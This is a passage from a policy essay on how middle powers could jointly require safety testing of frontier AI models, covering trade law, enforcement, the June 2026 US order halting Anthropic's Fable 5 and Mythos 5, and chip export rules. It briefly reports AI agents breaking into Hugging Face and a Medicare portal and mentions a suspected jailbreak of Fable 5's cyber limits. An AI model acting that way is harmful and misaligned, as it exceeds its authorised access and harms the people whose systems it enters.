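Market access gives the group little leverage over developers of open-weight models. Suppose such a developer earns $200 million a year in the group's markets at the same 40% margin. It would comply only if the chance of exclusion from those markets were above about 71%. Most of that threshold comes from the $50 million cost of testing. If the group paid for testing itself, the threshold would fall to 8%, but only for a developer that sold something in the group's markets and could not publish the weights from elsewhere.

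An exclusion would not keep the model out. Meta's licence barred Europeans from using some versions of Llama, but people can still copy the files across a border. The group could require cloud companies and model-sharing platforms to remove untested weights, and could forbid businesses to build products on them. This would reduce ordinary use of the model, but criminals would ignore the ban, and they are the users who matter most in a test for cyber or biological misuse.

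The problem will probably grow. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that unless governments intervene, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that only frontier models pose today. If so, testing the best closed models could give the group advance notice of what people would later be able to download, and time to strengthen its defences. The institutes can test open models without permission after publication, but they would need the developer's cooperation to test them beforehand, when a bad result could still prevent the release.

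### Models that nobody sells

To cover models that a developer uses only internally, the group could bar the developer from selling any products in the group's markets unless independent evaluators regularly reviewed the developer's most capable internal models. METR has carried out voluntary reviews of this kind.

Such a review would not delay any sales. If it cost $50 million a year, the developer in the example would gain by accepting it if refusing carried more than a 1% chance of exclusion from the group. But the condition would be harder to impose than these figures suggest, because the developer would object mainly to outsiders seeing its unreleased work.

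A company could also accept the review but withhold a model from it. Regulators would have to find out from employees, records of computing power or incidents. Chatham House notes that in October 2026 the British government said it would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. If several countries passed such laws, a developer would have to hide an incident from all of them, and if one found out, the others could impose penalties too. The group could reserve its longest exclusions for concealment, since a developer that doesn't expect to be caught will give less weight to any lighter penalty.

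### What does trade law allow?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would let the group require safety tests but would limit how it could write the requirement. The rules differ for goods and services. A model built into a robot would come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, and countries would probably treat this as a service under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about how to classify software that people download.

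The agreement on technical barriers lets a country regulate products for aims such as protecting human safety or national security. The country must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and restrict trade no more than necessary. It should normally base its rules on any relevant international standard, which also makes them easier to defend. The Network's guidance might not qualify as such a standard, because the WTO expects standards to come from bodies open to all WTO members. The group would gain some legal protection by taking its methods to a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It would also have to notify other countries of its draft rules and usually give exporters at least six months to adapt, except in an emergency.

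A country's duties under GATS depend partly on which services it has promised to open, and many countries have promised to open computer services. A country can still restrict these services where necessary to protect public order or human life, if it does not discriminate arbitrarily. In 2005, after Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on online betting, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict betting under a similar exception for protecting public morals. But the United States had not shown that it applied the restrictions equally, because one of its laws appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

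A group that tested OpenAI but exempted France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere to favour local industry would have the same weakness. A capability threshold would be safer, but the United States could still complain if only American and Chinese models crossed it. The group would then have to show that the threshold reflected the risk. Countries that recognise one another's tests must also give other WTO members an adequate chance to prove that their tests deserve recognition. This is another reason to let new members join on published conditions.

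Other trade agreements restrict what testers can demand. Canada and Japan have each promised the United States not to require access to a company's source code as a condition of sale. Both agreements make exceptions for regulators in a specific investigation or inspection. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. Testers could avoid that question by using the developer's ordinary interface. A rule requiring every developer to hand over its training code would likely be challenged.

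A WTO case would take years, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing country can therefore stall many rulings by appealing. Most governments would have a more immediate worry about American tariffs than about a WTO ruling.

### What if a member lets a developer off?

A developer facing a common test would have good reason to bargain with members one at a time, perhaps offering cheap access for public services in return for an exemption. The European Commission can take an EU country that fails to apply EU law to the Court of Justice, which can eventually fine it. A wider group would have no such court unless its members created one.

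One member's departure would have little direct effect on the developer's calculation. If a country that accounts for 5% of the developer's revenue left a group that accounts for 25%, the chance of exclusion needed to make testing worthwhile would rise only from 9.2% to 9.5%. The indirect effects would be worse, because companies elsewhere in the group could buy the model through a subsidiary in the country that left, and other governments might ask why their own firms should go without it. The developer would then have reason to think nobody would exclude it.

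The group could make private deals harder by having a joint panel recommend exclusions to all members at once. National authorities would still make the legal decision, but a government that rejected the recommendation would have to publish its reasons. Members would also need a way to grant exemptions in real emergencies, for example when a hospital network under attack needs an untested model to find the security flaw. Each exemption could cover a named user and expire after 30 days.

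If a member kept granting exemptions without good reason, the others could withdraw its benefits under the agreement and treat any model supplied through its territory as untested. These penalties would work best against a country that relied on the group's evaluators. They would be hard to use against the United Kingdom, because the other members would depend on its institute for access to unreleased models.

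## Can the arrangement work without the United States and China?

The British institute can test unreleased models only while American companies and the US government allow it. Middle powers can agree on common tests without the United States or China as members, but it is much less certain that they could run those tests if either government tried to stop them.

### Leicht's case against trying

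Leicht makes the fullest sceptical argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He addresses AI safety campaigners, but most of his argument applies equally to governments.

He thinks outside pressure does not change how American and Chinese companies build their models. The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to apply such pressure, and he considers its safety rules for general-purpose models its soundest part. But he expects a developer to seek the US government's help as soon as any of those rules becomes a real burden. He thinks laws that use a large market to influence foreign companies work best when mid-level officials negotiate them before politicians take much notice. AI is now too prominent for that, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American developers.

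Leicht accepts that a test before sale legally leaves companies free to build what they like. But he argues that if a developer can neither give up the market nor afford a separate model for it, the test controls development in practice, and that Washington will treat it as a control on development.

He also thinks the attempts do harm, because they let American opponents of safety rules dismiss them as a European import and use up middle powers' scarce bargaining power on a benefit for the whole world. He would prefer campaigners to help these countries defend themselves against misuse, keep their economies from losing income to American AI companies, and write better national strategies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly urge middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

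His prediction about the EU has not yet been properly tested, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had to pay a fine or change a model under the AI Act. He expects Washington to step in when that happens.

A better reply is that Leicht's own programme needs test results. A government cannot plan its defences against AI-assisted attacks without knowing what current models can do, and it would want that information even if it had given up on influencing the developer. On this view, he has a case against making sales depend on a test, but only a weak one against sharing the tests.

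Leicht's complaint about altruism applies to some measures more than others. To protect itself, Australia wants companies to report break-ins at its government's computers, whether or not other countries benefit. Leicht also allows that middle powers could influence AI development later if they first become stronger.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic for different reasons in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the think tank Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers mostly want access to the technology, and public budgets are tiny compared with private ones. Britain announced its institute in 2023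 with £100 million in funding over two years, which the researchers say is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

They conclude that rapid progress may be possible only when a disaster makes inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board. But crises do not reliably produce good rules. After comparing the responses to the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, they find that governments do best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems.

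This finding is the best answer to their pessimism. They recommend drafting agreements in advance, giving AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building channels between experts in different countries. A small group that tested models together would create much of this through its ordinary work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a related proposal, that the existing network of institutes should share threat information and support rapid response teams across borders.

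Events in the summer of 2026 partly test the theory. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal, leaders launched the Call for Control, Australia planned a regulator, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Governments therefore acted after events far less damaging than Chernobyl. However, none of these measures is binding yet, so Wilkinson and colleagues could reasonably answer that enforceable rules would require a larger shock.

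A crisis could also drive countries apart. When the US government learned in June of a possible way around a model's safeguards, it tried to cut off every foreign user.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

The US government supports some testing on its own terms. It reached testing agreements with developers in May 2026, and a voluntary White House Accord with AI companies followed in September. Donald Trump's objection is to rules from abroad. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

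Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and made the plan more specific in Washington in September. The two governments use different names for the dialogue in their announcements, which are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both promised to discuss risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

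Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement included this. At the start of December, it was not publicly clear whether the dialogue's own November exchange had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

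The incident channel is also unfinished. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

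This arrangement connects only Washington and Beijing, so it would not require either government to tell Ottawa if an American AI agent broke into a Canadian hospital network. Middle powers therefore still need their own system, although their reporting laws could later make it easier to connect the two.

China sounds more willing than the United States to cooperate. In May its foreign ministry said the two countries should promote AI governance together (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*), and in Shenzhen Xi called for them to address security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Neither statement commits China to letting foreign institutes examine its models. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right about China's objections to outside access, China might share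 testing methods but would refuse to let outsiders review a developer's training records. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so institutes could still test those models after release.

### The June halt

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, provide the clearest evidence of American power over foreign users. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public on 9 June 2026, but offered Mythos 5 only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure companies and biology researchers.

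The US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue the order that took both models offline on the evening of 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Existing Fable sessions ended in error messages, and developers had to move their software to other models. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available worldwide.

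The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak that would let users get past Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

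Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* notes that the UK institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. British customers still lost the model along with everyone else, so favourable results from an allied institute evidently did not protect its country's access. Members of a testing group that based their exemptions or cyber defences on a particular American model could lose it in an evening if the US government decided to remove it.

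The order shows that Washington can cut off access to the models, but it is little evidence of when Washington would do so, because it was not a punishment for anyone's regulation. It also harmed the United States, because American customers lost access. Next time, the government could write a narrower order and Anthropic could be prepared to separate its customers by nationality, which would make a longer cut-off easier to sustain.

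### Chips and trade

A group that wants to test open models or hold its own copies of closed ones needs advanced chips, most of which use American technology. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No licence is needed for qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved.

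The rule's stated purpose is to keep computing power from China, but it could also affect testing. A Singaporean institute might have to apply for a US licence to equip a test centre, while an American company in the same city would not. The US government can also add other countries to the list (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)), and it has said it could respond to tolerance of evasion with measures such as import restrictions (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule does help in one way, by removing an earlier, unenforced control on exporting model weights, which institutes abroad may one day want to hold.

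Trade threats can work without anyone carrying them out. Wilkinson and colleagues list fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU retreated from stricter technology rules. A small country that exports mainly to the United States might give up a testing law to avoid a tariff that would do it far more harm than an untested model.

Turning to Chinese suppliers would only change who holds this power. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that China could offer AI infrastructure to countries that had failed to secure their own, which would lock them into Chinese technology.

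### Four strategies

| Strategy | What testing would gain | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate middle-power regime | Members choose the tests and can make them compulsory | Possible loss of models, chips or trade | A large member makes a private deal, or Washington forbids developers to take part |
| A US-led coalition | Access to American developers and evaluators | Washington decides what is compulsory | The US government rejects binding tests or cuts off its allies |
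| A bridge that both superpowers can join later | Common methods now and a wider agreement later | Weaker duties at first | Members keep softening the text for countries that never join |
| A joint frontier model | A supplier to fall back on if the group excludes a developer | About $500 billion over four years | The model falls too far behind, or members cannot get enough chips |

LaForge and Orr's plan for a joint market-access condition is the most direct version of a separate regime. Brookings offers another reason for one, which is that middle powers without a framework of their own align with Washington by default. This strategy gives a group the most control over its tests, but it also depends the most on members staying united. Brazil, which LaForge and Orr wanted in their group, now needs American licences for advanced chips and would have to weigh that dependence before excluding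 an American developer.

The United States already leads a coalition on secure supply chains for chips, computing power and AI models, called Pax Silica. It had 24 signatories by the middle of 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The standards forum that company heads discussed with G7 leaders at Évian could give such a coalition a role in testing. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht also suggests that countries integrate particular industries with American AI development so that both sides benefit.

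Under this approach, Washington could leave tests voluntary while its allies gave up the option of requiring them. Membership also would not guarantee access to models, since the June order covered citizens of every allied country. Middle powers would need a written promise of continued access before they accepted American leadership on testing, and the US government would have to be willing to keep it.

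Franklin is among those who want the arrangement to be a bridge to the United States and China, and hopes a later US administration will adopt principles that others have already accepted. The United States belongs to the Network, and both superpowers have agreed to talk about AI risks, so common testing methods are the easiest place to begin. The group could publish a test that American and Chinese institutes could run on their own models without sharing the weights.

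American politics may also change. Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But Leicht points out that support for domestic rules does not imply support for foreign ones. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe's weakened AI convention suggests that a group would do better to set its minimum duties first and let the superpowers join on those terms.

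The most ambitious proposal is to build a rival model. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to a December 2025 estimate. Those companies also spend heavily on serving customers, so the gap in training spending would be smaller.

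A joint model would help with testing mainly by making it less painful to exclude a developer, and it would not have to be the world's best to do that. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most uses, although it advises Britain and Canada to cooperate on deployment and leave others to compete on model size. But the builders would probably need American-designed chips for years, and some safety campaigners object to adding another competitor to the race. The governments that paid for the model would also want it to pass the tests, so an outside evaluator would have to examine it under the same rules as OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

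### Britain's trade-off

The UK has tried to stay close to American developers while offering its institute's expertise to other middle powers. It signed the Paris Call but was not an early signatory of the more demanding Call for Control. Wilkinson and colleagues say the government promised to regulate AI, then focused on attracting American investment.

Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can break into a water company's control systems. If the institute sends the test transcripts to Norway without the developer's consent, it may lose access to the developer's next model. If it withholds them, Norway learns little from relying on British tests. Under the present voluntary agreements, the developer can largely decide whether Norway sees the transcripts.

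The June halt led some in the British government to look for more independence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, treated it as a question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion public investment in AI chips (AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*). This sum would pay for only a very small part of a joint frontier model, but the chips could help Britain and its partners test models that anyone can download.

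Britain could ask developers of closed models to let it share serious findings with named partners, and make that a term of its next agreements. Britain would be more likely to succeed if the EU's AI Office were examining the same models under its own legal powers. Developers would then gain less by withdrawing from the British tests, and the United States could not end the group's work by pressuring Britain alone.
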